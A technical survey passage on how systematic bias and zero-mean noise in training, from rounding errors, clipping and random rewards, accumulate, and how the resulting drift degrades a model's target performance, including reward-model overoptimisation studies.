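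The models' predictions were consistent with this explanation. On CIFAR-5m, the researchers switched a ResNet-18 from a batch size of 32 to 512 after 1,500 of 12,000 steps. Soon afterwards, its predictions differed from those of a large-batch model with the same loss by about as much as the predictions of two large-batch models with different random seeds differed. The result was the same for GPT-2-small over three pairs of runs. This is a loose standard because different seeds can produce quite different predictions, but the CIFAR-5m result also held when the runs started from the same weights.

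The theory suggests that 1,500 steps were enough for the drift to appear in the ResNet-18 runs, though they may have been too few if the network-dependent factor in the predicted time scale is large. That time scale is about B/η² steps multiplied by this factor. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a batch size of 32, B/η² is 12,800 steps without momentum. The runs' momentum of 0.9 makes the drift about 100 times faster, because it multiplies both the scatter and the response to a slope by 10.

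The language-model test is harder to interpret because it used Adam, with a learning rate of 0.0006, and theories derived for plain SGD do not give a time scale for Adam. The run lasted 4,800 steps, too few to show much about a drift that might take hundreds of thousands.

The theory also gives a reason to expect repeated and single-pass training to differ. Blanc, Damian and their colleagues start from a model that already fits its training data almost perfectly, where the loss no longer determines which way the weights move along the surface. A model in its first pass through new text is still learning, so the ordinary slope of the loss is much larger than at a minimum. In Yang and colleagues' tilted valley, even a slight slope was enough to overcome weak noise.

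Regularisation, meaning any pressure towards simpler or smaller solutions, can help even on fresh data. On CIFAR-5m, a small amount of weight decay lowered the test loss in single-pass training, so the absence of a benefit from SGD noise is not simply because regularisation is useless in that setting. Vyas and colleagues also cite a 2021 analysis in which Smith and colleagues found that SGD noise favours smaller gradients within a single epoch. This preference is compatible with the absence of a benefit if it changes the weights but has little effect on the outputs.

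Vyas and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to the weights. They say noisy and less noisy runs do not follow the same path through weight space in any simple sense, partly because of symmetries between hidden units, and they leave a more careful version of the claim to later work. Their evidence comes from losses and predictions on test data from the same sources as the training data. A noise-induced drift along directions that are flat for those sources would not change either measure, even if it changed the model's answers to other kinds of input.

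## Rounding errors and random rewards as tests of the distinction

Bias and noise are hard to test separately in a real training run because most changes affect both. Rounding is an exception. Computers store each weight with a limited number of digits and round off the rest. The usual rounding method can repeat the same small error at every step, while an alternative makes larger errors that average to zero. Researchers can switch between the two and see which does more damage. Reinforcement learning with coin-flip rewards is another test. The rewards contain no information, so any steady change in the model must come from something else, such as the training algorithm.

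### Adding 0.001 a thousand times

BF16 is a 16-bit number format that many developers use to train language models. It keeps seven binary digits after the point, so the numbers it can represent between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart, or about 0.0078.

Suppose a weight starts at 1.0 and every step should raise it by 0.001. Round-to-nearest, the default method, replaces each result with the closest number that the format can represent. The closest such number to 1.001 is 1.0, so the weight stays at 1.0, and the same thing happens at every later step. After 1,000 steps the weight should be 2.0, but it is still 1.0.

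Stochastic rounding picks one of the two neighbouring numbers at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the unrounded value. In this example it raises the weight from 1.0 to 1.0078 with probability 0.128 and otherwise leaves it at 1.0. The average increase is 0.001 per step, so after 1,000 steps the average weight is 2.0, with a standard deviation of about 0.08 across runs.

At any single step, stochastic rounding is less accurate than round-to-nearest. Its error has a standard deviation of 0.0026, whereas round-to-nearest is off by 0.001. But round-to-nearest makes the same error every time, so its total error matches the typical total error of stochastic rounding after seven steps and is about 12 times as large after 1,000.

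The bias of round-to-nearest can also have the opposite sign. Between 0.25 and 0.5, BF16 numbers are 0.00195 apart. An update of 0.001 is slightly more than half of that, so each one is rounded up and raises the weight by 0.00195, almost twice as much as it should. At 0.5 the spacing doubles, and the weight stops moving.

### Stochastic rounding in language-model training

The same thing happens to real weights. BF16 values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so under round-to-nearest an update smaller than about 0.00006 leaves a weight of 0.02 unchanged. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, which often falls below that level late in training. Developers usually avoid the problem with mixed precision, which does most of the arithmetic in 16 bits but uses extra memory to keep a 32-bit copy of the weights that accumulates the small updates.

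Ozkara, Yu and Park (2025), in *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training*, dropped the 32-bit copy and rounded the weight updates stochastically. They trained models with up to 6.7 billion parameters and report better validation perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts unseen text) than with mixed precision. Training was up to 1.54 times as fast and used 30% less memory.

Earlier attempts to train with stochastic rounding did worse than mixed precision, with 7% worse perplexity in one case and 2% worse loss in another. Ozkara and colleagues point out that those attempts used the same learning rate for both methods, and argue that stochastic rounding needs a higher one. The rounding error has variance u(Δ − u), where u is the size of an update and Δ is the spacing between neighbouring numbers. Its standard deviation relative to the update is √(Δ/u − 1), which shrinks as the update grows.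 For a weight of 0.02, the noise is 3.3 times the update when the update is 0.00001, and 1.2 times when it is 0.00005.

Even unbiased rounding can delay a run. Suppose a weight should move up by half a spacing in each of two steps, after which the updates shrink to a tiny fraction ε of a spacing. After the two steps the average weight is correct, but in a quarter of the runs the weight hasn't moved, and its first move then takes another 1/ε steps on average. In a simulation with a decaying learning rate, a weight reached its target in 4,600 steps with 32-bit arithmetic and in an average of 7,700 with stochastic rounding. Raising the lowest learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00005 reduced the average with stochastic rounding to about 4,600.

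The higher learning rate used with stochastic rounding makes the comparison with mixed precision harder to interpret. In an experiment with a 350-million-parameter GPT-2, mixed precision diverged at the learning rate that worked well with stochastic rounding. Ozkara and colleagues suggest that rounding noise makes successive gradients less correlated, so training can stay stable with larger steps. If so, some of the advantage of stochastic rounding comes from the added noise. Plain BF16 training also does clearly worse than stochastic rounding, and this comparison is closer to a test of bias because the two methods use the same number format and differ mainly in how they round.

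Rounding noise also has a steady effect. Ozkara and colleagues derive that, for gradient descent with a very small learning rate, stochastic rounding acts on average like an extra penalty of ¼Δ|∂F| for each weight, where Δ is the spacing between representable numbers and ∂F is the slope of the loss F along that weight. The penalty favours regions with small gradients, and it can dominate and stall training if the spacing is coarse. It comes from noise with mean zero, as does the drift along a valley with changing walls.

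When a model is trained on several devices, each device keeps its own copy of the weights. If the devices rounded with different random numbers, their copies would diverge, so Ozkara and colleagues give every device the same random numbers for rounding.

### Running averages that stop moving

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient, which sets the direction of the update, and one of the squared gradient, which sets the update's scale. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training*, studied the effects of storing these averages in low precision.

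With the common setting β₂ = 0.999, each Adam step changes the running average of squared gradients, v, by 0.001(g² − v), where g is the new gradient. This means v should fall by at most 0.1% per step. If v is stored in BF16, half the spacing between adjacent values is 0.2% to 0.4% of v, so round-to-nearest cancels every decrease. It also cancels increases unless g² is at least roughly three to five times v. The stored average can therefore rise but not fall, and if the gradients become smaller, Adam keeps taking steps that are too short.

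Topollai and Choromanska call an update that leaves the stored value unchanged a stall. Their model predicts how often stalls occur from the number format, the rounding method and the averaging period. Its predictions were within three percentage points of the measured rates for models with between 60 million and 7 billion parameters. They also trained a 100-million-parameter model in which only the stored averages had low precision:

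| Format | Predicted stalls, round-to-nearest | Predicted stalls, stochastic rounding | Validation loss, round-to-nearest | Validation loss, stochastic rounding | Validation loss, resets only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 94.6% | 82.5% | 3.181 | 3.156 | 3.158 |
| 8-bit | nearly 100% | 98.9% | 3.193 | 3.160 | 3.159 |
| 4-bit | nearly 100% | 99.4% | 3.199 | 3.182 | 3.166 |

With full 32-bit storage, the loss was 3.155. In BF16, stochastic rounding still left more than 80% of the updates stalled, but it recovered almost all of the lost performance. When a stochastically rounded average changes, it moves by a full gap between representable values, which in expectation makes up for the steps when it didn't change. Most of the harm in BF16 therefore appears to come from the bias in the stalls. In the 4-bit format, where the gaps are much wider, stochastic rounding recovered only about 40%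 of the lost performance.

The resets in the last column return the averages to zero every few hundred or thousand steps. Representable numbers are closer together near zero, so small updates register until the average grows back. Resets slightly worsened the loss with 32-bit storage, from 3.155 to 3.161, which suggests that where they help, they do so by undoing stalls. The differences in loss are small, but round-to-nearest without resets gave the worst loss in every format.

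### A rounding bias that made training collapse

For more than two years, users had reported that GPT-2 training in BF16 with flash attention could run normally for several thousand steps before the loss exploded. Flash attention is a memory-saving way to compute attention, in which each token's output is a weighted average of vectors from the tokens it can see. In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) traced the failure to a rounding error with a consistent sign.

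They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on web text, computing the forward pass (the model's output) in BF16 and the backward pass (the gradient) in 32 bits. They recorded the exact sequence of data batches from a run that failed and replayed it in every later experiment, so the data could not cause differences between experiments.

Qiu and Yao then narrowed down the source:

- Flash attention normally works through the data in blocks. Without the blocks, training still failed.
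- Using flash attention only in the second layer was enough to cause the failure, and replacing it only there was enough to prevent it.
- Computing the attention output in 32 bits stabilised training, even with all other operations left in BF16. It was enough to do this for six of the twelve attention heads, the units that compute attention in parallel.

The attention output matters because the backward pass uses it to compute a number δ for each token, the sum of the output's entries multiplied by their gradients. An error in δ causes an error in the gradient of the query weights, the matrix that determines what each token attends to. For one batch, the exact gradient minus the BF16 gradient is

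α Σ cₜRₜ

where the sum runs over the tokens t, α is a fixed scale, cₜ is the error in δ for token t, and Rₜ is a matrix that gives the error its direction in weight space.

These errors accumulate if the cₜ tend to have the same sign and the Rₜ point in similar directions; otherwise most of them cancel. Here the Rₜ were similar across tokens and steps, with large entries in the same few columns. When Qiu and Yao summed the cₜ over steps 6580 to 6680, just before the failure, the running sum stayed positive. The errors therefore kept pushing the query weights in nearly the same direction. The spectral norm of the query weight matrix, the most it can stretch any input, grew abnormally, the activations grew with it, and the loss exploded.

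### Why the rounding errors had the same sign

Round-to-nearest, which rounds exact ties to the neighbour whose last digit is even, is not biased up or down for random numbers. The bias came from the particular numbers attention was adding.

To compute its weighted average, attention first gives each visible token a score, subtracts the highest score from all of them, and takes the exponential of each result. The token with the highest score therefore gets a provisional weight of exactly 1, as does any token tied with it, so their value vectors enter the sum unscaled. In the feature that Qiu and Yao examined, the values of these tokens were mostly negative.

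When two negative BF16 numbers of similar size are added, the result often needs one more binary digit than the format can hold. If that digit is 1, the result lies exactly halfway between two representable numbers. Smaller contributions from other tokens, also mostly negative, then push it just past halfway, so it always rounds to the more negative neighbour. In one example, an exact sum of −4.70399 was rounded to −4.71875. If the extra digit is 0, the rounding error has the opposite sign but is usually much smaller. The errors therefore don't cancel, and the attention output is too negative on average. The gradients in the same features were also negative, so the products that make up δ had positive errors.

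Qiu and Yao fixed the problem without increasing numerical precision. When several tokens tie for the highest score, their version subtracts a different constant, so that every provisional weight is below 1. The constant cancels when the weights are normalised, so the change has no effect in exact arithmetic, but in BF16 it breaks the pattern that gave the rounding errors the same sign. A small GPT-2 then trained for 600,000 steps without a loss explosion under two optimisers, and a larger one trained for 100,000 steps.

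This is stronger evidence about bias than the 32-bit experiments, because the modified version still rounds its results to BF16, whereas the 32-bit experiments removed rounding errors of both signs. Qiu and Yao also explain that subtracting a small fixed amount from every score, a simpler fix, would bring back the bias by making the provisional weights round consistently in one direction.

They also suggest why QK normalisation, which rescales the vectors that attention compares, helps stabilise training. Normalisation may remove the other condition for accumulation by making the error directions less similar, so that rounding errors with a consistent sign no longer add up.

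The detailed measurements cover only 100 steps of one run, shortly before it failed, so they do not show how long the bias had been present or whether it was constant. Replaying the same data also does not show how much the error direction depends on data order. Many users had encountered the failure, so it is not limited to one order. Qiu and Yao found similar error directions and tied scores in Llama-3.1-8B, but they do not claim that this model would fail.

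### Coin-flip rewards

Developers often train language models on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Several groups have replaced this reward with a coin flip, which gives every answer an expected reward of ½. The expected reward then doesn't depend on the weights, so its gradient is zero everywhere, and the updates should only cause the weights to diffuse.

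The algorithm in most of these experiments was GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt. It gives answer i a group-relative advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage makes an answer's tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If one of four answers earns a reward, its advantage is 1.73 and the other three have −0.58 each. The advantages in a group sum to zero because GRPO subtracts the mean.

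With coin-flip rewards, the advantage of each individual answer also has mean zero, because swapping heads and tails for the whole group reverses the sign of every advantage, and both outcomes are equally likely. The coin flips are unrelated to the content of the answers, so the average push on every token is zero at the first update after sampling.

GRPO can make several updates from the same set of answers, and it uses clipping to limit how much they change the model. Clipping is based on the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the answers were sampled. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once this ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once the ratio falls below 0.8.

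These limits have different effects on likely and unlikely tokens:

| Probability when sampled | Upper limit | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 (impossible to reach) | 0.72 |

Clipping lets an unlikely token gain only 0.004 in probability, while the token with probability 0.6 can gain 0.12. For the likeliest token, clipping can block decreases but never increases. Coin-flip rewards push that token's probability up and down equally often, so blocking some of the decreases leaves a net increase. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* describes the result as a fall in the relative likelihood of low-probability behaviour.

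### The disputed gains from random rewards

According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training with coin-flip rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or became worse, and most of the apparent gains disappeared on problems from a newer competition, AIME 2025.

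Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, attribute the gains to clipping bias, which makes the model do more of what it already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math models often write their solutions as Python-like code, without running it, and the answers they write this way are more often correct. Training with coin-flip rewards raised the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%. On this account, the algorithm turned random rewards into a steady push towards a habit that happened to be useful, and the model learned no new mathematics.

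Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree about the cause in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, where their results show that clipping isn't necessary for the gains. They trained the same model with coin-flip rewards several times, with and without clipping. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also trained, without clipping, a version of Llama that had already learned from a stronger reasoning model. Its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, although its gradients exploded at around step 150.

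Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that clipping is too weak to matter. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their Qwen runs, and they calculate that the unclipped training signal was on average at least 17 times as large as the correction made by clipping. But under coin-flip rewards the unclipped signal is essentially noise, while the correction may have a consistent direction. If it did, a correction one seventeenth the size of the noise would match the accumulated noise after about 17², or roughly 300, answers. At their batch size of 128, that is at most a few training steps. The experiments without clipping are therefore better evidence than the comparison of sizes.

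Chen and colleagues found that clipping had a steady effect on entropy, a measure of how varied a model's answers are. Entropy fell throughout training with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy could improve in either case, so a fall in entropy does not explain the gains. When they trained the Qwen model on harder competition problems, accuracy moved like a random walk and improved little.

Entropy can change steadily even without clipping. Chen and colleagues calculate that coin-flip rewards change the expected entropy by an amount proportional to the square of the step size. For a choice between two options, entropy falls on average if the likelier option has a probability below 0.824 and rises if the probability is higher. With an even split, any random change makes the probabilities less even, so entropy can only fall. With a very uneven split, entropy rises on average because the update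 multiplies or divides the odds of the likelier option by the same factor, and dividing them (towards evenness) raises entropy by more than multiplying them lowers it.

Chen and colleagues explain which models benefit by calculating how much of the ideal signal coin-flip rewards destroy. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, the expected loss of signal is n(G − n)/G. For a group of 16, it is 4 when half the answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. They conclude that stronger models lose less signal and are more likely to improve. However, the ideal signal is also n(G − n)/G, so the average signal that remains is zero for strong and weak models alike. The formula can explain why strong models fluctuate less during training, but not why they move towards correct answers.

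Oertell, Zhan and colleagues, also in 2025, dispute that random rewards reliably improve reasoning. With simpler algorithms, performance stayed flat under random rewards and rose only with correct ones. With GRPO and PPO, an older method that also uses clipping, performance could rise or fall considerably. In a simple choice problem with no language model, GRPO raised the probability of options that were already likely, while the basic policy-gradient method did not. These results support Shao and colleagues' claim that the algorithm has a bias, but not that the bias usually helps.

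The measured gains also have more ordinary explanations. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least outperform the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training. Some of the reported gains may only make up for a low starting score. The test problems may also have appeared in the model's earlier training data. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Chen and colleagues reply that a smaller Qwen model, which may have seen the same problems, did not improve in the same way.

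The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, and *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open. Clipping can favour likely tokens, and GRPO did favour likely options in the simple choice problem, but it is unclear how much of the 21-point gain came from this preference.

### How nonlinear functions create bias

Clipping is a nonlinear function, so equal and opposite inputs need not have equal and opposite effects. Neural networks contain many other nonlinear functions, which can also turn a disturbance with mean zero into a biased gradient.

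*On the Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Perturbed Forward-Backward Passes* (Kong, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) gives an example with the sigmoid function, σ(y) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ), which is an S-shaped curve. Suppose the correct input is 0, but a random error changes it to a or −a with equal probability. The average input is still 0. However, the curve's slope is 0.25 at 0 and lower at both a and −a, so the average slope is too low. For a = 1 it is 0.197, or 21% too low, and for a = 2 it is 0.105, or 58% too low.

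For small errors, a Taylor expansion gives the average slope for any smooth function f:

E[f′(y + error)] ≈ f′(y) + ½f‴(y) × (variance of the error)

The bias is proportional to the variance, so halving the errors cuts the bias to a quarter. It disappears if f is quadratic, because the third derivative f‴ is then zero. This matches the result for SGD on a quadratic loss, where zero-mean noise scatters the weights without shifting their average path.

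A gradient that is 21% too small still has the right sign, so with a single training example it would only slow down learning. With many examples, the bias can move the point where training settles, because the slope is too low by different amounts for some inputs and too high for others. The examples then contribute in the wrong proportions, and their gradients no longer cancel at the correct minimum.

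Kong and colleagues tested this on logistic regression, a simple classifier that uses the sigmoid, with 10 weights and 2,000 examples over 200,000 steps. They added random errors with mean zero to either the forward or the backward pass. With errors in the backward pass, the remaining gradient shrank towards zero as they lowered the learning rate. With sufficiently large errors in the forward pass, lowering the learning rate eventually stopped reducing the gradient. Backward errors with a nonzero mean had the same effect.

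The backward pass is less vulnerable because it multiplies gradients by slopes that the forward pass has already computed, and an error with mean zero still has mean zero after that multiplication. An error in the forward pass changes the slopes, which usually depend nonlinearly on the input.

Kong and colleagues also derive how often such errors can occur without slowing the usual rate of convergence. For general smooth losses, large zero-mean errors can occur in the backward pass at every step, but in the forward pass at only about √T of a run's T steps, or on the order of 1,000 in a million. The theorem gives an order of magnitude, and the experiment used a very small model, so neither gives a precise limit for a language model.

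Stochastic rounding is therefore safest where no nonlinear function follows. If the intermediate results of a forward pass are rounded this way, each rounded number is correct on average, but the gradient may not be. Ozkara and colleagues applied stochastic rounding to the weight update at the end of each step, where the average update stays exact. The zero-mean errors still have some systematic effect, because the rounded weights enter the next forward pass.

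## What accumulated drift does to the target objective

The harm that drift does depends on the slope and curvature of the target risk along the direction of the drift, so a short displacement can do more harm than a long one that changes nothing users care about. SGD measures neither the slope nor the curvature, because it only computes gradients of the proxy loss.

### From displacement to expected harm

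Take a direction along which the proxy loss is too flat to correct any drift, and let D be the accumulated drift after T steps. If the target risk R has slope a and curvature k at the starting weights, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

R(w + D) ≈ R(w) + aD + ½kD²

For a constant bias b and independent noise σ, E[D] = Tb and E[D²] = T²b² + Tσ². The expected change in risk is therefore

aTb + ½kT²b² + ½kTσ²

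Bias contributes one term proportional to T and another proportional to T². Noise contributes nothing on average through the slope, because runs that drift uphill offset runs that drift downhill. But it does contribute a term through the curvature, since at the bottom of a valley a move to either side raises the risk, and this term grows only in proportion to T.

Suppose training starts at a minimum of the target risk, so that a = 0, and take k = 1, b = 0.0001 and σ = 0.01:

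| Steps | Expected harm from bias | Expected harm from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 50 |

Bias and noise have moved the weights equally far at the crossover step, T* = σ²/b² = 10,000. After a million steps, bias has moved the weights 10 times as far as noise has and done 100 times as much harm, because harm grows as the square of distance.

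Away from a minimum, the slope can make a bias lower the target risk at first. If a = −0.1, drifting in the direction of the bias lowers the risk until the weights have moved 0.1. The risk then rises, and it exceeds its starting value only after the weights have moved 0.2, which takes 2,000 steps.

Strictly, b is the bias only at the starting point. As the weights move away, the target's gradient would pull them back more strongly, so the gap between the actual update and the ideal one grows. The displacement is still Tb because SGD never computes the target's gradient.

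The harm from noise adds up over every direction the target is sensitive to, whereas a bias acts along only one. Suppose there are 100 such directions, each with curvature k = 1 and per-step noise σ = 0.01, and a bias of 0.0001 per step along one of them. After 10,000 steps, the harm from noise totals 50 and the harm from the bias is 0.5. The two become equal only after a million steps, at 5,000 each. A bias can therefore clearly exceed the noise along its own direction long before it causes most of the total harm.

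### Where the expansion stops being valid

The expansion ignores changes in curvature. If the third derivative of the target risk is at most M in absolute value, the error is at most M|D|³/6, which can be as large as the quadratic term once |D| reaches 3k/M. With M = 1, that is a displacement of 3, which the bias in the example reaches after 30,000 steps. So the figures for a million steps illustrate the growth laws and are not a forecast.

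Real risks often have a ceiling, such as 100% for an error rate. The function 1 − exp(−D²/2) has the same curvature at its minimum as the example but never exceeds 1. After a million steps, bias alone would bring this risk to 1.00, and noise alone to an average of 0.90. The hundredfold difference almost disappears because either kind of drift alone takes most runs far from the minimum.

The expansion can also miss harm completely. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions only when some internal score crosses a threshold. At the starting weights, the risk may have no slope and no curvature, in which case the expansion predicts no harm however far the weights move.

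### Directions the proxy does not constrain

When drift moves the parameters in a direction that sharply raises the target risk but barely changes the proxy loss, training on the proxy loss neither corrects nor reveals the damage.

The training loss can fall even as drift raises the target risk. If the bias comes from a proxy loss with slope b/η, that loss falls by Tb²/η as the weights drift. With η = 0.01 and the same b, it falls by 0.01 over 10,000 steps while the target risk rises by 0.5. If the bias comes from rounding or another fault in the procedure, the proxy loss may hardly change.

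D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, fitted a standard epidemic model to simulated case counts from the start of an outbreak. The model has only two parameters, the transmission rate and the average infectious period. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the reciprocal of the infectious period, so the early data determine that difference but neither parameter separately.

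An epidemic with a transmission rate of 0.3 per day and an infectious period of 10 days initially grows at 0.2 per day, as does one with a transmission rate of 0.7 per day and an infectious period of 2 days. Both fit the early data, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first and under 5% in the second. Early growth depends on the transmission rate minus the recovery rate (one divided by the infectious period), so changing both rates by the same amount barely changes the fitting error but greatly changes the forecast. In the experiment, the infectious period at which gradient descent started largely determined the forecast, and some forecasts of the peak differed by orders of magnitude.

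### Runs that differ only in their random seed

Neural networks have such directions too. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, that differed only in random seed. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict accuracy on pixelated ones, so using it to choose the best copy would not have helped much. A larger model trained on more data still showed the effect, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary images and 1.9 on low-contrast ones.

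The same happened with language. The researchers pretrained the BERT language model five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate the similarity of sentences. All the models agreed well with human ratings, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. But the correlation between their gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

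Differences between seeds are noise by definition, and they come from the starting weights as well as the minibatches. They are evidence that training leaves some important directions free, but not of a steady push along them. D'Amour and colleagues similarly use "underspecification" for failures that vary between identically trained models and "structural" for failures that all the models share because the training data conflict with the intended use. A bias would cause the shared kind. In the pixelation test, the average fall of 56 points was far larger than the scatter, though pixelation also removes information that any classifier would need.

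Later work treats this as a general problem. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) argues that minimising training error can't guarantee good behaviour on other kinds of data, so developers have to supply more information about the task. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds variation between seeds to a statistical model of false claims that one medical imaging method beats another. Including this variation raises the evidence needed to make such a claim.

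Scatter between seeds doesn't always keep growing. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between language models that differed only in seed. The models became similar early in training, then diverged sharply, and then all but the smallest slowly converged again. Larger models converged faster in this last phase, and convergence was slower for rare words than for common ones. Agreement between seeds suggests that the noise is small, but it doesn't rule out bias, because two runs with the same bias can agree closely while both move away from the target.

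### Saturating gains and a steady bias

Training usually improves the target at first, so harm from drift shows up only when it exceeds the gains. Suppose useful learning lowers the target risk by 1 − e^(−T/2000), so that it achieves 63% of its possible gain in 2,000 steps and almost all of it in 10,000. Add the harm from the same bias as before, ½(0.0001T)²:

| Steps | Gain from learning | Harm from bias | Net improvement |
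|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.39 | 0.005 | 0.39 |
| 2,000 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| 5,000 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 15,000 | 1.00 | 1.13 | −0.13 |

Performance peaks at about 4,700 steps, when the harm from one more step equals the gain. By about 14,100 steps, the model is no better than it was at the start.

Reducing the bias mainly slows the decline and has less effect on when the peak occurs. A bias ten times smaller moves the peak from 4,700 steps to about 12,100, because by then there is almost nothing left to gain and even a tiny harm per step is enough to reverse the trend. The model returns to its starting performance ten times later, at about 141,000 steps.

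Noise alone can make performance rise and then fall, so this pattern does not prove that there is a bias. If the bias is zero and the noise is 0.01 per step, the harm after T steps is 0.00005T, and performance still peaks at about 4,600 steps. But the later decline is linear in the number of steps under noise and quadratic under bias.

### Reward overoptimisation

The best-known measurement of such a curve comes from reinforcement learning with reward models. Measuring it with human judges is hard because accurate estimates need a great many comparisons, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score served as the target throughout. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these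 labels, then optimised language models against the proxies.

As the language model moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The gold score followed a simple curve in d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model:

gold reward = d(A − C ln d)

where A and C are fitted constants (the formula fails very close to the start). The curve peaks at d = e^(A/C − 1) and returns to zero at e^(A/C), about 2.7 times as far out. Larger proxy models had smaller values of C and so had higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger language model started with a better gold score and gained less, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

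Random errors in the proxy can't easily explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing answers with higher proxy scores then still raises the gold score, by half as much on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, which it scores unreliably. If so, the bias grows as the weights move, and a model that assumes constant bias may understate the later harm.

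They also tested best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score then followed d(A − Cd), a linear gain minus a quadratic loss, with different constants. This method changes no weights, so a flawed score can cause overoptimisation without accumulated SGD steps. Searching through many answers can reach ones on which the proxy is wrong, as drift can.

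*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) found the same pattern in methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The study trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4 as the judge. With loose limits on the KL divergence, performance often peaked after a quarter of the training data, then fell as the KL divergence kept growing. The decline began during the first pass through the data, so repeated examples can't be the cause. Correcting for answer length changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

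### What the growth of KL divergence suggests

The KL divergence between a model and a slightly changed copy is approximately ½fD², where f measures how strongly the outputs respond to movement in that direction. Substituting the growth laws gives an expected divergence of

½f(T²b² + Tσ²)

The divergence therefore grows quadratically with the number of steps when the drift is a straight line, and linearly when it is a random walk.

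Gao and colleagues report that, without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of steps. This suggests that the model's outputs moved in a nearly constant direction. Late in the pretraining of the Pythia models, by contrast, the outputs moved apart more slowly than they would in a random walk.

The straight-line interpretation is inferred from the growth law. Some of the movement is intended learning, since the gold score rose early on. The quadratic formula also applies only to small changes. As Gao and colleagues point out, some changes raise the KL divergence without affecting either reward, so part of the growth may be unrelated to the proxy.

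A 2026 study examined how much KL divergence a reward model can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a limit for an idealised task of choosing among answers whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed. With a KL divergence of at most K and M comparisons, the expected gain, in standard deviations of the true reward, is at most

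√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further can't raise this limit, and it exposes the model to more of the proxy's errors.

They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, a curve in √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, a curve in ln M explained 99.0%, and a curve in M explained only 57%. For the larger proxies, √ln M fitted significantly better than ln M.

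Combining this limit with quadratic KL growth gives a rough estimate of how many more steps extra data allows. If p = 1, raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases the useful KL divergence from about 7.1 to 13.3. If the divergence grows as the square of the number of steps, 500 times as much data allows only about 37% more steps. This is an extrapolation, because Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n sampling and a similar reweighting of fixed answers, neither of which trains the language model.

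### Near-linear paths in reinforcement learning

More direct evidence about the path of the weights comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a fixed rule checks each answer. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line to each weight's value over training for 12 combinations of model, data and algorithm, using models with up to 32 billion parameters. The median R², the share of a weight's variation that the line explains, was between 0.73 and 0.87. For the log-probabilities of individual tokens, the median R² was between 0.73 and 0.84.

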